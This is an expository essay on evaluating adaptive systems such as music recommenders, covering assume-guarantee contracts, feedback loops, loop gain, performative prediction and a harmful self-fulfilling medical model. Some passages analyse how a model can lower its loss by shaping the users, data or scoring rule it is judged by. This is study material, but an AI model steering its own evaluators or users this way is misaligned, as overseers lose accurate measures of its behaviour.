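# Evaluating adaptive systems that change their environments, users and evaluators

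## The task, the environment and the evaluator as separate contracts

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to the data it receives. Recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products a website shows each visitor, are one example. To evaluate an adaptive system, someone has to decide what it should do, provide conditions for it to work in, and score the result. Evaluators usually settle these matters one at a time and then leave them fixed. But an adaptive system can change its working conditions, its users' habits and even how its operators score it, so separate results for each part may no longer describe the whole.

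### A recommender tested on last month's clicks

A music service wants to replace its recommender. At the start of October, its engineers train a candidate on all the clicks logged before 1 September, withhold the September clicks, and have the candidate list ten songs for each user. The score is the fraction of the songs users clicked in September that appear in their lists. If users clicked 1,000 songs and the lists contain 300 of them, the candidate scores 0.30. The old recommender scores 0.27 on the same test, so the candidate wins.

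The *system* here is the recommender with the software around it, and its *policy* is the rule that turns a user's record into a list. The *task* is to put songs that the user will choose into the top ten. The *environment* is everything that the system acts on and receives data from: the catalogue, the app and the *users*, whom we name separately because they can learn and change their minds. The *evaluator* is the scoring procedure together with the people who choose it, and the *score* is the number that the procedure produces. The engineers judge the candidate over a month, which is the *evaluation horizon*. The *optimisation horizon* is much shorter if, as is common, training rewards the policy only for the next click.

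Real tests look much like this one. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, list the last day, week or month as typical test periods. They consider a test on old data closest to deployment when it uses a single cut-off date for all users. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a large dataset for testing recommenders, has a one-day test period, with a 30-minute gap after the training data to mimic the delay before a newly trained model goes live. Each user's record stays frozen for the whole day, although a real-time service would refresh it within tens of seconds. Many researchers do not split the data at a single date. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) covers 88 papers from three years of the field's main conference, of which 30 split the data at random and 22 held out each user's last action.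 Either way, the training data can include clicks that came after the ones the model has to predict. Predicting clicks with that data is a different task from the music service's, even if the model and the log are the same. Mancino and colleagues accordingly treat a score as a property of the model and the test protocol together.

### Three contracts

In systems engineering, a contract is a statement of what one part of a system assumes about the rest and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Engineers write it as a pair (A, G). Kang, Ganlath and colleagues (2024), in *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, use a car's adaptive cruise control as their example. The assumption A is that the network delivers information about the vehicle ahead within 100 milliseconds. The guarantee G is that the time to collision never falls below 3 seconds and that the car keeps returning to a gap of at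 most 20 metres. A component M satisfies the contract if every behaviour of M that meets A also meets G:

A ∩ beh(M) ⊆ G

where beh(M) is the set of M's possible behaviours.

If the delay rises to 150 milliseconds, the assumption fails and the contract no longer requires anything of the cruise control. It could brake, accelerate or switch itself off and still logically satisfy the contract. Kang and colleagues regard this as a limitation and add a rule for how far the guarantee may weaken as the assumption fails. For example, the car may leave a larger gap but must keep the 3 seconds. Evaluations have the same limitation, usually without any such rule. If a score depends on an assumption that has failed, the score may still be right, but the evaluation no longer justifies it.

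Contracts let engineers work on one part at a time. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens them to component datasheets, which let a designer use a part without knowing how the manufacturer made it. Engineers check each component against its own contract, then combine the contracts into a specification for the whole. This works only if the parts fit together. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for this kind of reasoning, defines an environment of a contract as any component that satisfies the contract's assumptions, so a component's neighbours have to behave as its contract assumes.

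For the music service, the contracts come out roughly as follows.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Task | September's clicks record what users wanted | A policy that lists those songs does the job the service wants done |
| Environment | A new policy leaves users' tastes and choices as they were | The September log can stand in for what users will do after deployment |
| Evaluator | The candidate had no access to the September clicks, and nobody alters the scoring rule in response to a candidate | Identical lists get identical scores, and more hits get a higher score |

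The *partition* divides an evaluation into task, environment and evaluator, each described independently of the others. *Separate-contract analysis* checks each row on its own and combines the results, as if no part changed another. When every assumption holds, we can infer from the candidate's higher score that it will serve users better.

The environment row matters most, as recommender researchers have long known. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Recommendation Systems*, Shani and Gunawardana explicitly assume that users' behaviour when the service collected the data is similar enough to their behaviour once the new recommender is running. They conclude that a test that relies on this assumption cannot directly measure the recommender's influence on its users.

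The three contracts are an organising device, not an established theory, and the relevant literatures use other names. Software engineers use the terms assume-guarantee reasoning and design by contract, the latter of which *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits to Meyer. Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues (2018) give a book-length treatment in *Contracts for System Design*. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) make a similar division with different symbols. They combine a core system C with an environment E, written C ⊗ E, and test the combination against a goal γ that it must meet and a fitness function φ that it should do well on. They always apply φ to C ⊗ E, never to C alone. Recommender researchers call a deployed system's influence on its own data algorithmic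 confounding or closed-loop feedback, and forecasting researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the outcomes it is scored on.

### The static evaluation pair

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reduce an evaluation to a pair (D, μ). D is a test distribution, meaning the range of situations and interactions that the test draws on and how often each occurs. μ is a scoring function, which turns the system's behaviour under D into a number. For a policy π, the score is

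score(π) = μ(π; D)

and the evaluation is *static* if the evaluators fix D independently of π. In the music service's test, D is the September log and μ is the share of clicked songs that appear in the lists. Size and variety make no difference to the definition. A test with a thousand tasks from fifty countries is still static if the same thousand tasks await every policy, as opposed to an evaluation in which D itself depends on the policy.

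With a static pair, anyone who has the log and the scoring rule can repeat the test. They can also compare systems, because any difference between two scores must come from the policies. Shani and Gunawardana give a counterexample in which a researcher trains algorithm A on one film-rating dataset and algorithm B on another. If A does better, nobody can tell whether A is the better algorithm or had the better data. A static pair also helps engineers find the cause of a drop in score. If the candidate's score falls from 0.30 to 0.24 after someone edits the training code, and the test clicks and the scoring rule haven't changed, the fault is in the policy.

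Tests on old data are also cheap and pose no risk to real users. Mancino and colleagues cite a count that found more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on them. Their repeatability is partly theoretical, since 202 of the 517 papers in Mancino and colleagues' own sample either omitted how they had prepared the interaction data or left it to a reference. Shani and Gunawardana give these tests the modest role of discarding poor candidates so that a few good ones can go on to expensive trials with people.

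For that job a static score may be adequate even when the environment responds. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that scores on recorded data correlated with performance in live interaction. This is evidence for static tests, though simulated users respond only as researchers have programmed them to.

Researchers who study sequences of decisions build a similar separation into their standard model, the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (such as what a user has played so far), a set of actions (the lists the recommender could show), transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward R, such as one point for a click. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones, and so acts as a kind of optimisation horizon. The policy π picks the actions.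 The model allows a system to affect its surroundings by changing the state, but it holds fixed P and R, the rules that govern state changes and rewards. Trivedi and colleagues argue that deployment breaks this condition, because people, institutions and other software observe a policy and adapt to it, so that P comes to depend on π. A modeller can sometimes make P fixed again by including whatever adapts, such as the user's taste, in the state, but the state then contains something that cannot be observed directly in a click log.

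### Three feedback paths

For month t, write π_t for the policy in use, U_t for the users' tastes and habits, D_t for the clicks that they produce, and μ_t for the scoring rule. At the end of the month the engineers choose the next policy, π_{t+1}, by scoring candidates on D_t with μ_t. Influence can then travel along three paths:

- the system path, π_t → D_t → π_{t+1}
- the user path, π_t → U_{t+1} → D_{t+1} → π_{t+2}
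- the evaluator path, π_t → μ_{t+1} → π_{t+2}

A static evaluation removes all of these arrows. It takes one D and one μ and holds them still while π varies.

On the **system path**, the policy determines which songs users see, and therefore which clicks the log can contain. The data at each step depend on the data from every earlier step. In an example from *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), two users with different tastes both rate a drama highly. The recommender then shows them only dramas, so it never collects the ratings that would tell them apart.

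All of this can happen without anyone's taste changing. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. At each step, a user picked one item based on how much she liked it and its place in the list. The weight for place n was n^(−0.8), so an item in tenth place counted for about 16% of what it would have counted for in first. The users' choices grew more alike, but the users did not benefit correspondingly more from them. The paper also reports that when an old recommender has shaped the log, a test on hidden clicks favours candidates that resemble it. The music service's comparison of 0.27 with 0.30 was therefore not quite fair, because the old recommender had chosen much of what users saw in September.

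In the **user path**, the system changes people's tastes or behaviour. A listener may come to like what the service keeps playing, which changes her taste, or she may start skipping songs on purpose to steer it, which changes only her behaviour. The log changes in both cases. Trivedi and colleagues mention students who reorganise their studying around AI tutors and job applicants who may rewrite their CVs once employers screen them by algorithm. These examples, from a position paper, illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large the effect is.

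The **evaluator path** runs through the scoring rule. Netflix's public prize competition scored recommenders by their error in predicting star ratings. As Chaney and colleagues recount, the company later replaced the five stars with thumbs up and thumbs down and came to treat ranking as the main task. A policy tuned to predict stars now faced a different test, on which earlier gains might count for little. The episode shows μ changing, but it does not show that the recommender's own behaviour caused the change, as the full loop would require.

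A single deployment can also involve more than one of these paths. In Trivedi and colleagues' hiring example, applicants adapt to the screening software while recruiters revise their criteria, so the users and the evaluator both change. The *coupled system* is the evaluated system together with everything that responds to it.

### Drift and induced change

Not every change in the data is feedback. In December people listen to Christmas music, and they would do so if the service had no recommender at all. Ordinary *drift* is change that would happen without the system. *Induced change* is change that the system brings about. One can put the difference as a comparison between policies. Let D_{t+1}(π) be the clicks that users would produce next month if the service ran policy π this month and a common policy next month. Under pure drift, D_{t+1} differs from D_t, but D_{t+1}(π) = D_{t+1}(π′)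 for any two policies π and π′. If the two differ, some of the change is induced. (The common policy next month is there to isolate what carries over. The direct effect of showing different songs appears at once, in D_t.)

The distinction matters because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data. Retraining works for a seasonal change, such as demand for Christmas music, until the season ends. It can make induced change worse, because the fresh data carry the system's own influence into the next policy. In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, more cycles of recommendation and retraining made users' choices more alike.

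Engineers cannot separate the two kinds of change using a log from a single policy, because both appear only as differences between months. They need a comparison. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes one possible baseline, an "open loop" platform that shows users random items. A service can also randomly assign users to one of two policies. Both groups go through the same December, so a persistent gap between them is hard to attribute to the season. This comparison measures only the induced change that occurs during the experiment, so a taste that takes a year to form will not show up in a one-month trial.

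## When separate analysis is valid and why time undermines it

The music service's verdict may be right in October and wrong by the following summer. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Results for separate parts combine only while each part's assumptions stay true.
2. Each part's behaviour affects whether another part's assumptions are true.
3. These effects persist after the interaction that caused them.
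4. They accumulate over the horizon, meaning here the number of rounds for which the verdict should hold.

If all four premises are true, a verdict that is correct for one round may be wrong over many rounds. It could still hold, though, if the accumulated change does not affect the verdict or even favours the winner. Each premise is false for some ordinary systems, and separate analysis is often good enough for those.

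Some results hold even when an assumption fails. In Kang and colleagues' proposed scheme for weakening guarantees, an engineer can set the permitted weakening to zero, which requires the component to deliver its full guarantee even when the assumption fails. Comparisons can also hold. If users' new habits add 0.05 to both recommenders' scores, the music service gets 0.35 for the candidate and 0.32 for the other recommender instead of 0.30 and 0.27, so the candidate still wins.

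Separate analysis can also be valid when the parts don't affect the assumptions made about each other. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, so a meteorologist can score the forecast against old weather records.

A spell checker with a fixed dictionary and no memory changes the document it checks, but that doesn't affect how it checks the next one. Engineers can test it on a thousand documents in any order and get the same results. But its users have memories, and someone who has relied on it for years may stop proofreading and miss wrong names that no dictionary would catch. The effects vanish only if nothing in the coupled system, including its users, retains them.

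Finally, an effect can last without growing. When an app moves its play button, users learn the new position once, and the move has no further effect on them. One more test after they have learned it is enough to evaluate the change.

### Contracts that rest on each other

When the parts do affect each other's assumptions, their guarantees can be circular. Suppose the recommender meets its guarantee if the users meet theirs, and the users meet theirs if the recommender does. Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to work out whether it is logically valid to accept both guarantees.

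*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) presents a Composition Principle for computer systems, which allows a conclusion about a whole system under three conditions. The components' guarantees must together imply the desired result. Those guarantees, plus any assumptions about the outside world, must imply every component's assumptions. Each component must also satisfy its own contract. This reasoning is circular, because the guarantees and assumptions support each other, but it is sometimes valid.

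Their later paper, *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), has a very small example. One process keeps copying the variable d into c, and another keeps copying c into d. Both variables start at 0. Now consider two pairs of contracts:

- c is always 0 if d is always 0, and d is always 0 if c is always 0.
- c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually does, and d eventually becomes 1 if c eventually does.

The two processes satisfy all four contracts. We can correctly conclude from the "always" pair that both variables stay at 0. If we reasoned the same way from the "eventually" pair, we would wrongly conclude that both variables reach 1. They never do, because each process only copies the other's 0.

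"Always 0" is a *safety property*, which can be violated only at a definite moment. The first process to write something other than 0 would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract forbids. Since there can be no first violation, there can be none at all. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, a claim that something good happens sooner or later. A process violates it by never writing 1, so there is no first violation to rule out. The main theorem of the 1993 paper therefore requires the assumptions about the environment to be safety properties, though the guarantees can include liveness.

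This argument also needs a stricter contract than the plain "if E, then M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. The plain contract is satisfied if E fails at any time, so the system could break M on Monday and still comply because the environment broke E the following Friday. Abadi and Lamport came to require that M stay true at least one step longer than E. Even then, M can fail once E has failed. If another component assumed M, its guarantee can then fail too, and so on around the circle.

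The music service could have contracts of both kinds. Suppose the service lists no explicit songs on a child's account as long as the child has never played one, and the child plays none as long as the service has never listed one. If no explicit song has been listed or played at the start, each contract can safely rely on the other. But suppose the service will eventually offer jazz to a listener if she eventually plays some, and she will eventually play some if the service eventually offers it. Both contracts hold even if the service never offers jazz and she never plays it. Much of what a service wants from a recommender, such as helping people find music they like, is a liveness property.

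Stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Abadi and Lamport give the example of software that assumes its user presses one key at a time. The software cannot stop her from pressing two at once. Similarly, users' tastes can change even when an evaluation assumes they are fixed.

Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, argues that a similar problem can arise within the software of AI agents that work across many sessions. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that stores its memory, connects it to tools and records its goals. Developers often update the two independently. If they designed the harness around how an old model used stored notes, a new model that relies on those notes more, or less, than the old one did can make the agent worse even though the notes haven't changed. Shen calls this *interface volatility* and argues that an agent can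 fail at the boundary between model and harness even when neither is wrong in isolation.

In Shen's example, an agent's memory contains an instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval still stands in one history, but in the other someone has replaced it since the last session. If the harness passes on the instruction without a date or status, the model receives the same input in both cases and must act the same way, so Shen concludes that it fails in at least one. Designers can leave out this information within a single session, where they assume that stored facts are current and goals still valid, but not over months.

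The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that always asked for confirmation would be safe in both histories, though it would ask some needless questions. Whether "neither is wrong" also depends on the specification. If the contract required dates, the harness would be at fault. Shen's position paper reports no experiments, so it shows how such failures can happen but not how often.

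### Loop gain

Assumptions rarely hold exactly in practice, so it matters whether small departures from them stay small. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) connects this question to contracts. Assume-guarantee reasoning is always correct when it isn't circular. When it is circular, a *small-gain condition* from control theory can be used to certify that the parts interact too weakly to amplify a disturbance.

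The *loop gain* g is the fraction of a change that returns to its source after one pass around a feedback loop. Suppose the engineers give jazz a small permanent bonus in the ranking, which by itself adds 1 percentage point to jazz's share of the lists. Each extra point in the lists adds 0.9 points to jazz's share of the clicks. After retraining, each extra point in the clicks adds 0.9 points to its share of the next lists. The loop gain is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the total effect after n rounds is

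1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

If g is between 0 and 1, this approaches 1/(1 − g) as the number of rounds increases. With weaker links of 0.3 each, g is only 0.09.

| Loop gain g | Total after one round | After five rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 3.43 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.44 | grows without limit |

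After one round, all four cases look identical. The first round produces a fraction 1 − g of the eventual effect, which is 91% when g is 0.09 but only 19% when g is 0.81. A one-round trial is therefore adequate for the weak loop but misses about four-fifths of the effect in the strong one.

Testing the links separately doesn't help much. Each link passes on only 0.9 of the change it receives, so a study of the listeners and a study of the retraining would both show changes shrinking. Jazz still ends up with more than five times the share that the engineers gave it.

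Several loops that reinforce a change in the same variable amplify it more than any one of them would alone. Climate scientists use the same formula for warming that causes further warming, and they add up the feedback factors before calculating the gain, as *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) explains. If the system, user and evaluator paths each return 0.3 of a change to the policy, any one of them alone would turn a change of 1 into 1.43, but together they return 0.9 and turn it into 10.

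All of this assumes linearity, meaning that the tenth extra point of jazz has the same effect as the first. A real list has a limited number of places, so jazz would eventually stop growing. The assumption matters even for moderate values of g. If the engineers know only that g is between 0.71 and 0.91, the formula gives a limit anywhere from 3.4 to 11.1, with most of that range above the central estimate of 5.26. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) finds that a well-known argument of this type about global warming is valid only when the underlying relationship is essentially linear. The effect disappears in climate models with genuinely nonlinear feedbacks. Loop gain is useful for identifying when a one-round test may mislead, but it does not reliably predict where a real service will end up.

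The sum also depends on the bonus staying in place. If the engineers remove it after one round, the extra jazz falls to 0.81 points, then to 0.66, and eventually to zero.

### Is there an exact boundary at all?

This section has so far treated the partition as a fair description until feedback disturbs it. On a more radical view, some systems never had an exact boundary with their environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, can modify herself, and has no well-defined input and output channels.

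Standard theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first considers, so theorems that assume it is no longer apply.

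Copies of a system also make it harder to evaluate. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and experiences should act as though its decisions control both, and answer that it depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". If a hundred firms buy the same trading program, each copy trades in a market that partly consists of the other copies. A static evaluation would replace the program and hold the market fixed, but an update to the program changes the market too.

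This is the strongest form of the case against separate contracts, since it makes the partition inexact from the start, before any effects accumulate. But an inexact boundary can still be useful. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) accepts that there is no hard line between an agent and its environment, and compares the problem to telling the United States from Canada when the two trade and people migrate between them. We draw boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable to help us describe what is going on.

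Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They studied *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts are strongly linked internally but weakly linked to each other. Their example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, and the whole building reaches a single temperature within days.

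Suppose one room starts at 24 degrees and its neighbour at 16, and that each hour the warm room loses, and the cool room gains, 1% of the difference between them. An engineer who ignores heat flow through the wall predicts that the warm room will stay at 24. After three hours it is at 23.8, so she is wrong by about a quarter of a degree. After five days it is at 20.4, and she is wrong by more than three and a half degrees. The 1% rate stayed the same throughout, so her error grew only because she relied on the prediction for longer.

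According to Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, the theory guarantees that for any standard of approximation short of exactness, some non-zero coupling is weak enough to meet it. They add that the theorems were strictly known only for linear systems, although Fisher had since extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the size of the error to the strongest coupling between the groups, among other properties.

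I think this is a good reply to the radical view, but the coupling has to be weak enough in the system that will actually run. A wall leaks at the same rate whoever rents the room, but a new policy may influence users through a link that the old policy hardly used. So the coupling that engineers measure under one policy can be a bad guide to the coupling under another, especially if they chose the new policy for its score on a measure that rewards this influence.

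### Testing more often

Why not just re-evaluate every week? If verdicts go stale, fresh ones should solve the problem, and often they do. Suppose users' tastes move by at most r points a week, the verdict tolerates a shift of m points, and the engineers need L weeks to run a test and act on it. They are safe if they test every T weeks, where

r × (T + L) ≤ m

If tastes move 0.2 points a week (r = 0.2), the margin is 1 point (m = 1) and the delay is two weeks (L = 2), a test every three weeks is enough. If tastes move half a point a week, they move by the whole margin during the delay, so no testing schedule works.

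The engineers may not need to repeat the full evaluation each time. Kang and colleagues attach a monitor to a component that continuously measures how far the component's assumption is from failing, or by how much it has failed. A music service could similarly track the shift in taste, if it had a way to measure it.

Comparing each test only with the one before can miss a large gradual change. In the jazz example, the successive increases after the first are 0.81, 0.66, 0.53 and so on. If the engineers investigate only when jazz's share has moved by more than 1 point since the last test, they will never investigate, although the total increase is approaching 5.26 points. They also need to compare each test with a fixed starting point.

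Frequent testing also needs a stable evaluator. If the team scores candidates by clicks in February and by listening time in April, it can't compare the two scores unless it changes the scoring rule at a planned checkpoint and scores the same candidates under both versions.

The problem is worst when the tests also train the system. The music service chooses each new policy by its score, so each test is a step in training, and moving from monthly to weekly tests sends changes around the loop more often. If g stayed at 0.81 per pass, jazz would gain 3.43 points in five weekly rounds, compared with 1.81 in two monthly rounds. But g would probably be lower for shorter rounds, since listeners would have less time to change, so the faster schedule isn't necessarily worse. Even so, the testing is no longer a neutral check. Engineers can avoid this by running some tests only to observe the system,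 without using the results to choose or train a policy.

### When the possibilities themselves change

Repeated tests can follow only the variables that the evaluators thought to include. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, separates systems that move within a fixed space of possibilities from systems that change the space. A conventional model has the form

dx/dt = F(x; θ)

where x is the list of variables and the modeller fixes both the list and the parameters θ in advance. The values may swing about chaotically, but no new variable can appear. For the other kind of system Adler writes

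dx/dt = F(x; P(t))

where P(t) stands for the lasting structures that the system's own history has produced, such as institutions, standards or strategies. A public policy, for instance, can create agencies and constituencies that then shape later policies.

When jazz rises from 10% to 15% of plays, the shares change within a fixed set of categories. But if musicians start making a new kind of track to suit the recommender, the old test has no category for it, and the engineers could not have measured its loop gain last year because it did not exist yet.

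A fixed space makes much stronger checks possible. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei, 2014) models systems with a finite, fixed set of states and a fixed number of ways to adapt, so a computer can check whether a system adapts successfully along every possible path, or only along some. The paper contrasts this with open adaptation, in which a system can gain new adaptive actions while it runs. Checking every path in the original model would not cover paths that use the new actions.

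It is much less clear how often real systems change their own possibilities. Adler describes a simulation in which random interactions produce patterns that last for different lengths of time. Long-lived patterns come to dominate, whereas the population stays varied if all patterns last equally long. Adler acknowledges that this shows selection without an explicit fitness rule, but does not demonstrate open-ended evolution or a literal increase in the number of dimensions. The distinction also depends partly on the modeller, who can sometimes add the missing variable beforehand, as with users' preferences, but only if someone has thought of it. An easy precaution is to count the plays that fit none of the existing categories, because if that number keeps rising, the test is covering less and less of what people listen to.

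## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

A static evaluation scores every candidate on the same data. This condition fails when enough drivers follow a navigation app, because the app's predictions then change the traffic they are scored on. If the app predicts that a side road will be quickest, drivers fill the road and the prediction turns out wrong. Conversely, if a bank predicts that an applicant will default and charges her more interest, she becomes more likely to default. Both are examples of *performative prediction*. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. Unlike cases of Goodhart's law in which people game a measure, performative prediction can occur when people are only pursuing ordinary goals, such as getting home.

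### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed test distribution with a rule that gives a different distribution for each model. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appear after an organisation deploys the model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, so lower is better. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it induces:

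PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ has two roles, since it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. Ordinary training varies θ only in the first role and treats the data as given. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model induces. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
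- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each candidate faces the data that it would itself induce.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can check stability with data from only one deployment, but to check optimality they would have to know how every other model would have changed the data, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out.

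The map also assumes that deploying the same model always induces the same data, regardless of the date or earlier models. This is weaker than the music service's assumption that a new policy leaves its users unchanged, but it can still fail.

### A stable model that is not the best one

Let z be the hours of jazz that a listener plays each week, and let θ be the music service's forecast of z. When the forecast is higher, the service shows more jazz and people play more of it, so that the mean of z is 1 + 0.25θ. The loss is

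ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ

For any fixed set of data, this loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of z. Each retraining therefore sets the new forecast to the mean that the previous forecast produced. Substituting the mean of z into the loss gives a performative risk of 0.25θ² − θ.

| Model | Forecast θ | Mean of z it induces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
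| After two | 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| After three | 1.3125 | 1.328 | −0.882 |
| Stable point | 1.333 | 1.333 | −0.889 |
| Optimum | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

Retraining approaches θ = 1.333, where the forecast matches what people play and further retraining changes nothing. The risk is lower at θ = 2, but retraining does not settle there because a forecast of 1.5 would have a lower loss on the data that θ = 2 induces.

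The optimum is also a wrong forecast, since the service predicts 2 hours and people play 1.5. It does well because the term −zθ lowers the loss when z is large. The squared error (θ − z)²/2 differs from this loss only by z²/2, which doesn't contain θ, so switching to it would leave every retraining step the same. However, if the spread of z around its mean stays constant, the switch would move the optimum to the stable point, 1.333. A term that depends only on the data can therefore change which model is best here, although engineers can ignore such a term in ordinary training.

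Under squared error, the stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For illustration, suppose an event's probability is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the resulting probability. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 75%, although the event then happens only 72.5% of the time. The average error is 0.2000 for the optimal forecast and 0.2006 for the stable one. Outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%, so a slight exaggeration lowers the error, and the loss rewards the model for changing its surroundings.

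### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where the three quantities describe the data and the loss:

- The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can move when θ changes by one unit. They measure this movement as the average distance that one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
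- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards in θ. If the curve is steep on both sides of its lowest point, a small push hardly moves that point.
- The *smoothness* β is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data change.

If θ changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best θ by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is an upper bound on the loop gain from the previous section, and retraining converges if the ratio is below 1. In the jazz example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the gap to the stable point shrinks to a quarter of its size each round. The forecasts 1, 1.25 and 1.3125 are the partial sums of 1 + g + g² + … with g = 0.25.

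Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle even when the data respond only slightly to the model. Suppose the loss is zθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and deploying a model θ sets z to 0.01θ. If the current model is θ = 1, then z is 0.01 and retraining picks θ = −1 to minimise the loss. That makes z equal to −0.01, so the next retraining picks θ = 1 again, and the cycle repeats. This happens because the loss is linear in θ when z is fixed, so its minimum is at one end of the range.

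Retraining can also fail because outcomes respond too strongly to the forecast. If the mean of z in the jazz example were 1 − 1.2θ, successive forecasts would be 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings would keep growing. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one improves convergence, both in theory and in experiments. In this example, if the service averages the data from its last two deployments, the forecasts after the initial 0 are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51, and they settle near 0.45.

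The condition guarantees convergence, but training can also converge when it isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues tested the condition in a simulation with 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the bank, but this did not change who defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The researchers also tried making only one small adjustment to the model per round. This method still converged for weak responses, even though none of the response strengths they tried met its theoretical condition.

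### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues also show that, for a strongly convex loss, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when z changes by one unit. If the jazz forecast has to lie between 0 and 2, L is 2 and the limit is 1. The actual distance is 0.667.

When people respond strongly, this limit can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is sure to converge. It also happens in a variant of the jazz example with the same loss, where the mean of z is 0.75θ and θ ranges from −2 to 2. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0. The performative risk is now −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

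The engineers would see nothing wrong when they retrain. At θ = 1, their average loss is −0.25. Retraining lowers it to −0.28 on the data they have, but when they deploy the new model, the data shift and the loss rises to −0.14. Each time they repeat this, the loss falls on last month's data but ends up higher after deployment than it was after the previous one. They can detect the problem by plotting the loss after each deployment.

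### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In all of these examples, the loss is meant to represent what the organisation wants. In medicine, a prediction model's score usually measures how well it predicts, but doctors and patients care about survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can keep or improve its score because it harms people.

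Their main example is hypothetical but based on realistic medical assumptions. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted.

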